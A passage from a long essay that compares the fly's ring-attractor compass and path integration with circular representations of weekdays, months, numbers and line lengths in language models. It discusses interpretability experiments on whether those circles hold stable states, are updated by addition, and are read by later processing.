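Mudarisov and colleagues' analysis treats attention as a fixed operation on a token's own vector and accepts candidates that are only approximately critical, so they call their labels descriptive and not proof of stability. Saddles are also easy to find in high dimensions. A state's direction in the smallest GPT-2 can change in 767 independent ways, and if a disturbance grows in any one of them, the direction isn't an attractor. A disturbance in Guda's few dimensions could therefore shrink even if disturbances in other dimensions would grow.

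A ring attractor would appear in such a search as an unbroken chain of critical directions. Each would be neutral along the chain, meaning that a turn toward the next would neither shrink nor grow. Mudarisov and colleagues found no neutral cases among the 140 they counted. But they weren't looking in the weekday plane, and a search for isolated points could easily miss a small circle.

### Attractors and chaos in generated text

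The studies above follow a state through the layers. Other studies look for dynamics from one generated token to the next, where the model really is recurrent. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, complete 61 prompts 20 times each. For 27 of the prompts, the model produced at least two correct and two false completions. Akarlar then copied an activation from a false run into a correct one, and from a correct run into a false one.

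Copying the false activation into correct runs at the most effective layer made 87.5% of them false. Copying the correct activation into false runs corrected at most 33.3% of them, and fresh attempts without copying were correct 10.4% of the time. Akarlar concludes that false answers lie in an attractor basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

Each rate for a copied activation comes from 24 trials, and the control runs tested only rescuing a false run, not spoiling a correct one. Fresh attempts at these prompts rarely succeeded, so almost any interference might have spoiled a correct run. The basin may also lie partly in the text, because the model rereads a false first word on every later pass and could stay on the false path without any attractor among its activations.

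Jaca and colleagues make an apparently opposite claim, that generation is chaotic. They added small random changes to a prompt's embedding, let the model generate text without random sampling, and compared its internal states with those of an unchanged run. The states diverged in sudden jumps but stayed within a bounded region. Attention and the feed-forward networks enlarged the differences, while normalisation and the residual connections limited them. One would expect such jumps if a small change had little effect until it altered a token, after which the model would be continuing a different text.

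Neither claim concerns a ring. Akarlar's two basins would be two separate resting states, and a chaotic system couldn't hold an angle steady because small differences in its state grow.

### Why recovery is the wrong sign

In most of the recovery experiments, the disturbance disappeared. A ring attractor should remove only some disturbances, because it has to keep a new angle. A model whose weekday state returned to Wednesday after every push would behave like a bump that slid back to its old angle after each laser stimulation.

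In a brain, the bump slides back when a landmark is in view, so Kim and colleagues could see the ring hold a new angle only because they had switched off the scene. The recovery experiments on transformers all left the prompt in place, so attention could still read it after the push.

They also did not target a circular feature. The closest study, *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), examines the weekday circle. Moving a state along the circle changed the model's behaviour in steps, not smoothly. Small changes to activations that a model produces itself usually have little effect on its output. Only seven regions of the circle showed this insensitivity. The model's own activations formed seven clusters, with none in the arcs between them.

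This counts against a continuous ring, in which no angle is more stable than another. *A Spiking Ring-Attractor Architecture for Representation and Control of Revolute Robot Joints* (2026) uses such a ring to control a robot's joint, which can stop at any angle, whereas a weekday has only seven values. But insensitive output doesn't show that the seven regions are attractors. Later layers might move a state towards the nearest day, or they might leave it where it is and still produce the same output.

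### The missing experiment

An experimenter could tell these possibilities apart by pushing a weekday state off its circle and, separately, along it, then following both changes through the remaining layers. The best place to push is the last token of a prompt, at a layer where its state already contains information about the day from an earlier word. The circle's plane may shift from layer to layer, so the experimenter would use undisturbed runs with all seven days to find the circle's centre and radius at each later layer.

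If the prompt's day is Wednesday, three pushes would be enough to start with. The first moves the state outwards by 17% of the radius. The second turns it 10° towards Thursday, which moves it almost exactly as far. The third turns it 40° towards Thursday, past the halfway point at about 26°. The experimenter would run each push twice, once normally and once with attention to earlier tokens blocked from the layer of the push onwards. Blocking attention is the equivalent of switching off the light, but it would also disrupt the model's other processing, so the undisturbed run used for comparison needs the same block.

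| If later layers act as | Pushed outwards | Turned by 10° | Turned by 40° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ring attractor | Returns to the circle | Stays at 10° | Stays at 40° |
| An unchanged copy | Stays off the circle | Stays at 10° | Stays at 40° |
| Repair of the original state | Returns to the circle | Returns to Wednesday | Returns to Wednesday |
| Seven resting points | Returns to the circle | Returns to Wednesday | Moves on to Thursday |

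A model might do some of each. Computing which day comes two days later may itself rotate the state, so the experimenter should measure every angle relative to the undisturbed run. Pushing the state by the same amount in an unrelated plane would show whether any recovery is specific to the weekday circle.

Slow recovery is harder to rule out, because a model has a limited number of layers. If each layer removed 2% of a displacement, 67% would remain after 20 layers, and the state would seem to stay where it was pushed. Repeating the pushes at several depths would help.

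### Which claim would suffer

In the fly, the limit to one bump supports the vehicle claim. If the experiment found no ring attractor in the transformer, the claim would lack that support there. Suppose a text leaves open whether a meeting is on Monday or Thursday, and the model's state is the average of the points for those two days. On an ideal circle of radius 1, that average lies only 0.22 from the centre, pointing halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. A ring attractor would soon turn such a state into a full-sized bump at a single angle. In a transformer, the average might persist and even be useful as a record that the day is uncertain.

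The vehicle might then be seven vectors, one for each day of the week, which the model can mix and which lie in a circle because of the statistics of text. Defending the circle as a single vehicle would require other evidence, such as the test result that it doesn't split into two simpler features and the finding that outputs depend on the angle.

The claim to representational status would be weakened only on accounts that require a representation to last after contact with its source ends, and a copy can meet that requirement. The vector at the last token still encodes the day of the week at layers where attention no longer reads the word "Wednesday".

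If a transformer could not hold every point on a circle, that would not weaken the claim about content, because the stability of the fly's ring never showed that the bump stands for heading. But if a state can settle at only seven points, it probably doesn't represent anything between two days. This hardly matters for weekdays, but it would matter more for months, where the content may be the time of year, which changes continuously. A model whose states could settle at only twelve points would be better described as representing months than dates within them.

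## Updating the ring by adding up movements or numbers

A compass that only held its angle would be wrong as soon as the animal turned in the dark. The fly's bump does more than hold. When a fly turns with no stripe in view, the bump turns too, so the circuit must be keeping a running total of the turns. This is path integration, and for heading it amounts to a sum:

heading now = starting heading + first turn + second turn + …

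Whenever the total passes 360°, we subtract 360°. An animal that faces 300° and turns 120° clockwise reaches 420°, which is 60°.

The same sum gives the month four months after November. If January sits at 0° on a circle of months and each month takes up 30°, November is at 300° and four months is 120°. The answer is again 60°, which is March. A fly and a language model could both arrive at 60° through very different processes.

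### How a turn moves the bump

The fly's compass neurons take input in the doughnut-shaped ellipsoid body and send output to the protocerebral bridge, a handlebar-shaped strip that crosses both halves of the brain. One bump of activity in the ellipsoid body therefore produces two in the bridge, one in each half. A second group of cells, the P-EN neurons, carries the activity from the bridge back to the ellipsoid body, but to a slightly different place.

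Pisokas and colleagues divide the doughnut into eight tiles, each 45° wide. Compass neurons in tile 5 excite P-EN neurons in both halves of the bridge. The P-EN neurons in one half then excite tile 4, and those in the other half excite tile 6. While the fly walks straight, the excitation of the two tiles is balanced. During a turn, the two halves receive different signals about the turning speed, so one tile is excited more strongly. The bump moves toward that tile, inhibition silences the tile it is leaving, and the P-EN neurons at the new tile continue the process. In the locust, the shift is half a tile.

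*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* shows how this loop lets the bump track the fly's orientation in darkness. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, which uses a map of the fly's neurons and synapses, distinguishes two types of P-EN neuron, each of which responds to both heading and turning speed. It adds that head movements probably also shift the bump, though nobody had yet established this. According to *Integration of optic flow into the sky compass network*, the P-EN bump nearly overlaps the compass bump when the fly turns slowly and moves farther from it as the fly turns faster.

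The rate equation shows why this adds up turns. In the ring with very many neurons described earlier, the excitation that keeps a bump centred on ψ is cos(θ − ψ). Suppose, as a simplification, that all of it passes through P-EN neurons, half of it landing an angle s too far clockwise and half an angle s too far anticlockwise. A clockwise turn strengthens the first half by a proportion u and weakens the second by the same proportion. The excitation at θ is then

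½(1 + u) cos(θ − ψ − s) + ½(1 − u) cos(θ − ψ + s),

which equals

cos s cos(θ − ψ) + u sin s sin(θ − ψ).

The first term has the shape of the bump and maintains it, provided that the connections are stronger by a factor of 1/cos s to make up for the spreading. The second term pushes the bump along the ring, and nothing opposes a push in that direction. The bump therefore moves at a speed of

dψ/dt = u tan s / τ.

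With s at 45° and τ at 0.1 seconds, a 15.7% imbalance between the two halves moves the bump at 90° a second. If u is always proportional to the turning speed, the bump travels as far as the fly turns and stops when the fly stops. The bump's position is the running total of the fly's turns, so the ring doesn't need to store that total separately.

The proportion has to be right, however. If the bump moves 10% too slowly, a turn from 300° to 60° takes it only to 48°. Turning back by the same amount would undo this error, but ten such turns in the same direction would leave the bump 120° off. Turning back doesn't reliably undo random errors, whose typical total grows with the square root of the number of turns, as a resting bump's wandering grows with the square root of time. A landmark removes the accumulated error by pulling the bump to the right place.

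### Position as a sum

An animal can track its position in the same way, except that each movement has a direction as well as a length. If it walks 3 metres east and 4 metres north from its nest, it can add the two movements to work out that the nest is 5 metres away. It must measure both directions against the same reference, so it needs a compass before it can keep track of position.

Chen and colleagues describe how grid cells are thought to add up movements. Signals about the animal's movement push the activity across the torus, as turning signals push the bump round the ring, and landmarks and boundaries correct the result. In a module whose lattice has a spacing of 50 centimetres, a walk of 120 centimetres along one axis of the lattice takes the activity round the torus twice and leaves it where a 20-centimetre walk would have, so the module's activity doesn't show how many full circuits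 it has made.

### Gallistel's argument

The psychologist Randy Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, argues that adding up movements in this way illustrates what makes an internal state a representation. Mathematically, an animal's position is the sum of its movements. If the brain adds up signals about those movements, a process inside the animal parallels one outside it.

The technical word for such a parallel is a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves an operation. Let R(h) be the position of the bump when the animal faces h. If the mapping is a homomorphism, then for every turn t

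R(h + t) = R(h) + r(t),

where r(t) is the shift that the turning signals produce. We can turn the animal and then find the bump, or find the bump and then shift it, and we reach the same place either way. Gallistel calls a homomorphism "functioning" if the system exploits the parallel in its dealings with the world. An animal that sets its course home by its running total, and gets there, meets that condition.

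Gallistel adds two more requirements. The internal state must be causally connected to whatever it refers to, and running totals must not decay. If the total for distance from the nest shrank with time, the brain would represent the animal as getting closer to home while it sat still. He thinks neuroscientists have yet to find the kind of memory this requires. A ring attractor looks like a candidate, at least for a single angle, because the bump's position doesn't decay.

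The parallel alone is not enough for a representation. A coin with a circumference of 8 centimetres that rolls 20 centimetres along a table makes two and a half turns. Its angle adds up the distance as accurately as any ring does, but the coin represents nothing. A surveyor's wheel works in much the same way and does represent distance, because somebody reads it and relies on it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "functioning".

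The parallel between adding up movements and adding up numbers doesn't determine what the rings represent either, because it still holds under any rotation of the ring, as a structural correspondence does. Adding four takes November to March and eleven o'clock to three o'clock, so the addition alone doesn't show whether a ring represents months or hours.

Adding the operation to the order of points round a circle doesn't narrow down the seven ways of matching weekday points to days, because a step forward on the circle corresponds to the passing of a day in all of them. But something has to carry out the operation, and a system that gets its answer by moving a state round the circle exploits the arrangement, unlike one that looks up its answer in a stored list. Gallistel's argument is therefore most useful for asking whether a system exploits its circle. In a transformer, we can look for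 a state that moves round the circle to produce the answer.

### Adding angles by multiplying

A transformer can't move November forward four months by adding the two vectors. On a circle of radius 1, November has coordinates 0.5 and −0.87, and a step of four months, or 120°, has coordinates −0.5 and 0.87. They add up to zero, the centre of the circle. Adding the vectors for two points on a circle generally gives a vector in the direction halfway between them, not at the sum of their angles.

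Adding angles takes products:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

For 300° and 120°, the first line gives 0.5 × (−0.5) − (−0.87) × 0.87 = 0.5, and the second gives 0.87. Those are the coordinates of 60°, or March.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers trained on modular addition use these identities. Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number, as the hours do at twelve. The study was about grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, begins to answer new ones correctly. In their transformers, the circular method had been growing gradually before this improvement became visible.

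*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out the steps for a network that adds modulo 113:

1. The network places each number on five circles, on which a step of one covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 parts in 113 of a full turn.
2. On each circle it uses the identities to find the angle of the sum.
3. It compares this angle with the angle of every possible answer, adds up the cosines of the differences, and picks the answer with the highest total.

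Other researchers named this the "Clock" algorithm. With 113 numbers, a single slow circle would barely separate the right answer from its neighbours, because the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. With the five circles weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies a simpler network with no attention and finds that each neuron settles on a single rotation speed. The random starting weights determine which speeds survive training. These circles form because the task requires them, whereas a circle of months can come from word counts before a model has to do any arithmetic.

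### Number addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent each number as a point on a "generalised helix", a straight line combined with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the circle of period 10 gives the number's last digit, and the position on the circle of period 2 shows whether it is odd or even.

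They traced how one of the models, GPT-J, computes a sum. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and later ones turn it into an answer. When the researchers replaced an activation with their fitted helix, the model kept much of its ability to add, which is good evidence that it uses the shape. They could not find the step that applies the identity for the cosine of a sum, so the claim that the models add by a "Clock" method is based on the inputs and outputs of the crucial layers. Small transformers can also use another method, nicknamed "Pizza", that starts from half the summed angle.

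Whether a model needs circles to add depends partly on how its numbers are split into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) studies models trained on addition from scratch. When an answer spans several tokens, the model must compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, which forces it to develop circles. When the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and whether circles appear depends on the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training.

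### November plus four in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months, weekdays and hours by adding ordinary numbers and converting the result. It does not turn a circle of twelve months, as one would expect of a model that has one. For November plus four, it would compute 11 + 4 = 15 and then convert 15 to March.

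The months lie in a circle at the token that names the starting month. But the model combines the month with the number of months at the last token of the prompt, in the feed-forward network of layer 18. Their first clue was that they could not reliably recover a circle of answers at that token until layers 22 to 25.

The better evidence comes from swapping activations between prompts. Feucht and colleagues used training to find a small subspace that carries the result, then moved its contents from one prompt to another. When they moved the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the month 14 corresponds to. Conversely, moving the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model answer 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers. A circle of months would not distinguish them, so at this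 stage the model represents the full sum.

The count does lie on circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle of period 10, 11 sits at 36° and 4 at 144°. These angles add up to 180°, the position of every number that ends in 5. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feed-forward network, perform most of this computation for all four kinds of question, including plain sums. Disabling them cut the model's accuracy at plain addition from 95% to 24%. Llama's feed-forward networks multiply two readings of the same vector together. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading responds to the month, day or hour and the other to the number being added. The angle-addition identities require products of this kind.

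The model's mistakes fit this account. It got 82% of month questions right for steps of up to a year, and most errors came when the answer passed December. On a circle, January follows December just as April follows March, so a system that rotated a circle should handle "two months after December" as easily as "two months after March". On month questions that the model got wrong, Feucht and colleagues found the correct sum inside it in 63% of their swaps, so in those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

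On Gallistel's criterion, this result is mixed. Llama has an internal operation that mirrors addition, and it uses the result. But the operation runs on numbers. Only the addition and the later conversion to a month together correspond to months passing round the calendar, and the researchers did not analyse the conversion. The month circle may still matter at the start, where the model has to read "November" as 11, but the model does not add by rotating it. Feucht and colleagues caution that they studied one model and only questions that add forwards, so another model might rotate its months.

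### Counting the characters in a line

The closest thing to path integration in a language model is keeping count of the characters in a line of text. Some text, such as old emails and computer code, breaks its lines at a fixed width. To predict where a line will break, a model must know how many characters the line already contains, how many it may contain and how long the next word is. The model isn't given any of these directly, because its input tokens are whole numbers that don't indicate length. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the breaks well by the third line, for every width they tried from 15 to 150 characters.

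The model has learned to store each token's length in the token's vector. Attention heads in the first layer add up these lengths, each head covering a different part of the line. One head attends to the previous line break for about the first four tokens, then spreads its attention over the preceding four to eight tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so while the head attends only to the line break, its output favours character counts near 4 × 4 = 16. Once it has stopped attending to the break entirely, the token must be further along, and the output favours counts of up to about 48. The head then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

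No single head could produce the full count. Each head in the first layer contributes a nearly straight line in activation space, and several of these lines add up to a curve. The five most important heads in that layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93 (1 is perfect), and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions held 95% of the variance among these averages, and within them the counts lay in order along a twisting curve. A straight line would have been worse. Placing 150 counts on one line would either put neighbouring counts too close to tell apart or require enormous vectors for the largest counts. The model's next step also depends on rotating the curve along itself, which is impossible with a straight line.

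The model compares its count of characters in the current line with the line's width. At each line break, it also stores the number of characters since the previous one. Another set of heads rotates the curve of counts relative to the curve of widths so that, for example, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50. Such a head attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever its width. One head can't estimate the remaining space precisely, because its output is similar for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Together, about three heads with different offsets give evenly spaced estimates of the number of characters remaining.

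The model's late layers represent the room left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

### Changing the count and fooling it

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six dimensions at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.

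Gurnee and colleagues then edited the count in a single prompt. The line was 42 characters long and the limit was 50. The next word, "aluminum" with a full stop, needed ten characters, so the model should break the line. They subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. The model's prediction of a line break changed as they varied the substituted count, even when they edited only the six dimensions.

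They also found inputs that disrupt the count. In files that record changes to code, "@@" marks a place where the count may need to restart. When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminium prompt, heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tested had only a moderate effect. The few that did serious damage were mostly code symbols or separators, and the damage correlated with how much each pair drew the heads' attention away from the line break.

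Whether the model misperceives the length of the line, much as a fly misjudges its heading when the apparatus misleads it, depends on what the curve stands for. If it stands for the number of characters in the line, the count after "@@" is wrong. But it could instead stand for the number of characters since the last mark that usually starts a count. The count would then be right, and the error would come later, when the model compares it with the line's width. The first reading seems better to me, but only because the count is mainly used to predict line breaks, and here it fails at that.

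### Adding in order and adding all at once

The fly and the model compute the same kind of sum in different ways. If ℓₙ is the size of the nth step, the fly's ring follows the rule

totalₙ = totalₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ,

and forgets each step once it has added it. Haiku works out

totalₙ = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

afresh at every token, with several heads covering different stretches of the line at the same time. It can do this because the earlier tokens are still there for attention to read. A fly can't go back and read its earlier turns.

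| | Fly's heading | Haiku's character count | Llama's month sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Signals about the fly's own turns | Lengths of the tokens in the line | A month and a number of months |
| How it adds | One small shift after another | Several heads at once, over two layers | One main step, in layer 18 |
| What carries the past forward | The bump's position | The text and its stored vectors | The prompt |
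| What limits the error | Landmarks | A line break, where the count restarts | Nothing comparable |

In the fly, every error therefore stays in the total until a landmark removes it. In Haiku, a disturbance to the count at one word doesn't necessarily affect the count at the next, although second-layer heads also use the first layer's estimates and could pass some of the disturbance on. But if the model gets the length of a long word wrong, every later count in that line that includes the word may be wrong.

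Haiku's count still gets less precise as the line goes on, because each feature for a high count covers a wider range. A decoder that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count from activations after the second layer was typically off by about five characters. Error grows with distance in both systems, but in the model it comes from coarser coding of large numbers rather than from noise accumulated in a running total.

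A transformer can also add sequentially by writing out each step. Asked for the day three days after Friday, a model might write "Saturday, Sunday, Monday". Each forward pass then moves one day on from the last word, and the text holds the running total. A skipped day would make every later day wrong, just as a missed turn would make the fly's later headings wrong.

The inputs also differ, since the fly's signals carry information about its own movements, while Haiku's carry information about lengths of text, whoever wrote it. This difference seems unimportant for content. A passenger who isn't steering can still track a car's heading by adding up its turns, and token lengths are related to line length at least as reliably as turning signals are to heading.

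### A compass that can't add up turns

The removal test uses an imagined fly whose P-EN neurons pass on no turning signals. Its compass neurons still form a ring attractor, and landmarks still set the bump. In the light, the bump follows the fly's heading, perhaps with a short delay, but in the dark it stays where it was. If the fly faces 300° when the lights go out and then turns 120°, the bump remains at 300°, and the fly sets off in the wrong direction because it relies on the bump.

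As with the rat that loses sight of its landmarks, we can call the fly mistaken only if its bump still represents heading. A hiker's magnetic compass doesn't add up turns either, yet it represents north. Gallistel's definition allows this, since it covers parallel relations as well as parallel processes. Path integration is one way to make the bump reliable, but the bump can represent heading without it.

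Without this updating, though, we would have less evidence about what the bump represents. In the light, a bump that follows the fly's heading also follows its angle to the stripe. In the dark, the fly can't see the stripe, so a bump that keeps turning with the fly is hard to explain as a response to the stripe's appearance. The bump might still stand for the angle to a remembered stripe, but fewer possibilities remain.

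A transformer can therefore represent the things it counts without keeping a running total. Haiku's character count has most of what made Gallistel's example persuasive: a sum that parallels a real length, a dependable link to that length, and a use for the result. The month circle in Llama 3.1 8B has less, because the adding happens elsewhere. This doesn't prove that the circle lacks content, but anyone who claims that it represents months will have to point to some use of it other than rotation.

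## Whether anything downstream reads the ring

A bump could track a fly's heading perfectly without affecting the fly's behavior, and tuning curves can't rule this out. To test for an effect, researchers have to alter the heading signal and watch how the animal behaves. They have done this by silencing the cells and by making them signal a wrong heading.

### Flies without a compass

Giraldo, Leitch and colleagues (2018), in *Sun Navigation Requires Compass Neurons in Drosophila*, tethered flies inside a cylinder of lights and used a bright spot 2.4° wide as an artificial sun. A flying fly turns by beating one wing more widely than the other, so the apparatus moved the spot according to that difference. Each fly settled on its own heading. One kept the spot about 92° to one side. When a fly flew again, it tended to choose a heading similar to its earlier one. After a two-hour break, a fly's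 two headings differed by 63° on average, compared with 84° for randomly paired flights. When the flies saw a dark vertical stripe instead, they generally kept it in front of them.

The researchers then silenced the compass neurons by giving them an extra potassium channel, which makes it hard for a neuron to fire. They did this in three genetic lines, with 54 to 64 flies per line in the first sun trial, and used 111 control flies. The silenced flies could no longer hold the sun off to one side and kept it in front. When they flew with the stripe, they did not differ significantly from the controls, so they could still see, fly and steer.

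The effect was clear in two of the lines. The researchers drew 10,000 random samples of 50 control flies from the second sun trial, and fewer than five samples had headings as tightly bunched as those of the silenced flies. For the third line, about 1% of samples were as tightly bunched in the second sun trial and 10% in the first. The researchers suspect that this line had less of the extra channel.

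On their interpretation, a fly with these neurons silenced can't compare its current heading with its preferred one, so it falls back on a reflex to fly towards light. The experiment shows that flies need these neurons to hold a course, but not that the bump's position sets the course, because the neurons could be necessary without representing it.

### Flies with the wrong heading

Moving the bump is a more specific test. In *A neural heading estimate is compared with an internal goal*, Green, Vijayan and colleagues (2019) rotated the heading signal in walking flies. The flies slowed down and turned to bring the signal back. The size of the turn was consistent with the size of the rotation, according to *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals*, an account from Rockefeller University, where the researchers worked.

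Suppose a fly's goal is at 90° on the ring, and an experimenter moves the bump from 90° to 120° while the fly is facing its goal. If the fly steers by the bump, and nothing else corrects the bump, it will turn 30° to bring the bump back to 90° and walk off in the wrong direction. If the neurons only made the fly more active, moving the bump without changing its size should not affect the fly's behavior.

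Experimenters can move the bump by activating the cells that normally shift it. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* describes giving one type of P-EN neuron a receptor for the chemical ATP, then puffing ATP onto the branches where these neurons receive input. The compass then registers a turn that the fly hasn't made.

### How the steering circuit reads the bump

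In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a circuit in the fly that compares its heading with its goal direction. Both angles are relative to the world, but the output is relative to the fly's body, since the fly has to turn left or right.

Here is one model of how such a comparison works. The heading signal and the goal signal each form a cosine wave around the ring, so we can treat each as an arrow pointing at an angle. One group of cells adds the goal arrow to a copy of the heading arrow that is shifted one way, and a second group adds it to a copy shifted the other way. The longer of the two sums determines which way the fly turns. Take arrows of length 1 and shifts of 90°, which keep the arithmetic simple. If the fly faces e degrees to the left of its goal, the sums have the lengths

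right-turning group: 2 cos((90° − e)/2)
left-turning group: 2 cos((90° + e)/2).

When the fly is on course, both lengths are 1.41 and it goes straight. When it faces 30° left of its course, the lengths are 1.73 and 1.00, so it turns right. When it faces 30° right of its course, the lengths swap and it turns left.

These formulas depend only on the difference between heading and goal. This would explain why the bump's position for a given heading can vary from fly to fly without doing harm. If one fly's bump and goal are both 40° further round the ring than another's, the two flies steer identically. Consistent with this, Giraldo and colleagues found that the offset between bump and sun did not predict which heading a fly preferred.

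The fly's compass therefore passes the demanding form of Williams's first test, causal sensitivity, because later processing responds to the relation between two positions on the ring as well as to each position. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control* also traces the route towards the muscles, showing strong anatomical pathways from the central complex, the region that contains the compass, to the neuron DNa02, whose activity predicts large steering movements.

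### Rats in the dark and upside down

A 2017 experiment on rats comes close to applying Williams's second test, success relevance, which is whether a closer match between ring and world improves performance. Researchers used light to inhibit the nucleus prepositus, a brainstem region that helps carry signals from the inner ear to the head-direction system. In the dark, the rats' head-direction cells became unstable, although the rats still moved about normally. The rats also set off for home in the wrong direction, and the size and direction of their errors were in the range expected from the cells' instability.

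The rats' errors were roughly as large as the errors in their compass, although brain damage could have caused many other kinds of error. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers disturbed a region upstream of the compass that also helps to control eye movements. If other circuits rely on that region's signals, some of the rats' errors may have come through those circuits.

Animals can also find their way without the signal. Head-direction cells lose their directional tuning when a rat is upside down. Gibson, Butler and Taube (2013) found that upside-down rats could still reach an escape hole from two familiar starting points, apparently by habit, but failed from a new one. An experimenter who tested only familiar starting points might have concluded that nothing reads the head-direction signal.

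### Whether use justified the claim about heading

Neuroscientists spoke of an internal compass long before they had most of this evidence. *The vestibular contribution to the head direction signal and navigation*, a 2014 review, notes that lesion studies indicated the signal was important, but that its exact contribution to navigation was not well understood. In flies, Giraldo and colleagues believed that theirs was the first experiment to impair behaviour by manipulating the compass network, three years after Seelig and Jayaraman described the bump. So the tuning, rather than demonstrated use, first persuaded researchers, probably helped by the expectation that an animal with such a signal would use it.

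Whether the claim is justified still depends heavily on use. If Giraldo and colleagues had silenced the neurons without changing any behaviour, and Green and colleagues had rotated the bump without changing the flies' course, an observer could still read the fly's heading from the bump, as a forester can read a tree's age from its rings. But we would have little reason to call the bump the fly's compass, or to say that the fly was mistaken when the bump was wrong.

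The bump's use therefore matters more to the claim than attractor dynamics or path integration, since the bump can represent heading in the light without either. Sensory coupling seems as important as use, but use is the main reason to think that the bump is a representation at all, while coupling is the main reason to think that it represents heading. A ring that steered the fly but wasn't reliably linked to the direction the fly faced would be an unusual motor controller rather than a representation of heading. Evolved function is harder to compare, because it concerns how the ring came to have its use.

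### Finding circles by their shape

In language models, too, evidence of the shape came before evidence of its use. Engels and colleagues found their circles by examining the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. Training penalises an autoencoder for each dictionary entry it uses to rebuild an activation. A point on a circle has two coordinates, so a dictionary with only a couple of entries for the circle would often need both at once. Training therefore favours many entries spread around the circle, each close to some of the points.

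To collect these entries, the researchers linked any two whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold and treated everything joined by a chain of links as one cluster. (They also used a second clustering method.) If the dictionary had one entry for each day of the week, evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days would have a similarity of 0.62 and days two steps apart −0.22. A threshold of 0.5 would link only neighbours, but those links would still join all seven days into one cluster.

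Engels et al. scored 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 on how hard each was to split into simpler features. The clusters for days, months and years, which they had already found by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes. These results don't show whether GPT-2 uses its circles, because the method examines only which activations occur.

### Two calendar tasks

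They then looked for tasks that might need the circles. One prompt reads "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Combining the seven days with seven step sizes (the "two" in this example) gives 49 prompts, and a similar prompt about months gives 144. They took the model's answer to be the day or month name it scored highest.

| | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
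| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

Mistral and Llama do far better than chance, especially on months. But both do badly on the same arithmetic written as plain modular addition, with numbers in place of days. So they don't seem to handle weekdays with a general routine for adding modulo seven.

### Replacing one point

The main experiment changes the model's position on the circle and nothing else about the day. The researchers collected the activations at the token that names the starting day, kept the five directions in which these varied most, and fitted a plane in which the seven days lie as close as possible to evenly spaced points on a circle. They then replaced the token's vector with

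average vector + B(c − c̄),

where c is the ideal point for a substitute day, c̄ is the average vector's position in the plane, and B converts a position in the plane into a vector in the residual stream. The average is over all the prompts, so the point on the circle is the only thing left in the vector that can distinguish one day from another. The researchers calculated this point from the day's number and did not copy it from another run of the model.

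If the prompt is about two days from Monday and the substitute is Thursday, a model that reads the circle should favour Saturday over Wednesday. Each weekday prompt had six substitutes and each month prompt had eleven, for a total of 294 weekday edits and 1,584 month edits.

In the early layers, changing the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the substitute day. The result was strongest for weekdays. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

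Changing the circle usually worked better than replacing all five main directions and leaving the rest of the vector alone. This suggests that the rest also carries some information about the original day, which is why the researchers averaged it out. The experiment therefore shows that the model can work out an answer from the circle alone, but not that it normally does so.

A further test compared edits in two planes at layer 8 of Mistral, one fitted to the task and one from the autoencoder, which contains the circle that clustering had found. Edits in the fitted plane raised the new answer's score above the old one's by 2.58 on average, which makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the old one. Edits in the autoencoder's plane raised it by 2.01, or about 7 times as probable. When the same two planes were used at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still worked, with a gap of 2.32,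 but the fitted plane had almost no effect. So the circle found by clustering is one the model reads, or very close to one.

### The angle, the radius and the order

Engels and colleagues also tested how Mistral reads the circle by setting the state to points where no day lies. At layer 5 they tried 100 angles at each of 21 radii, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius, and recorded the model's top answer. They conclude that the angle encodes the day. This closely resembles the fly, where the angle of the bump guides steering.

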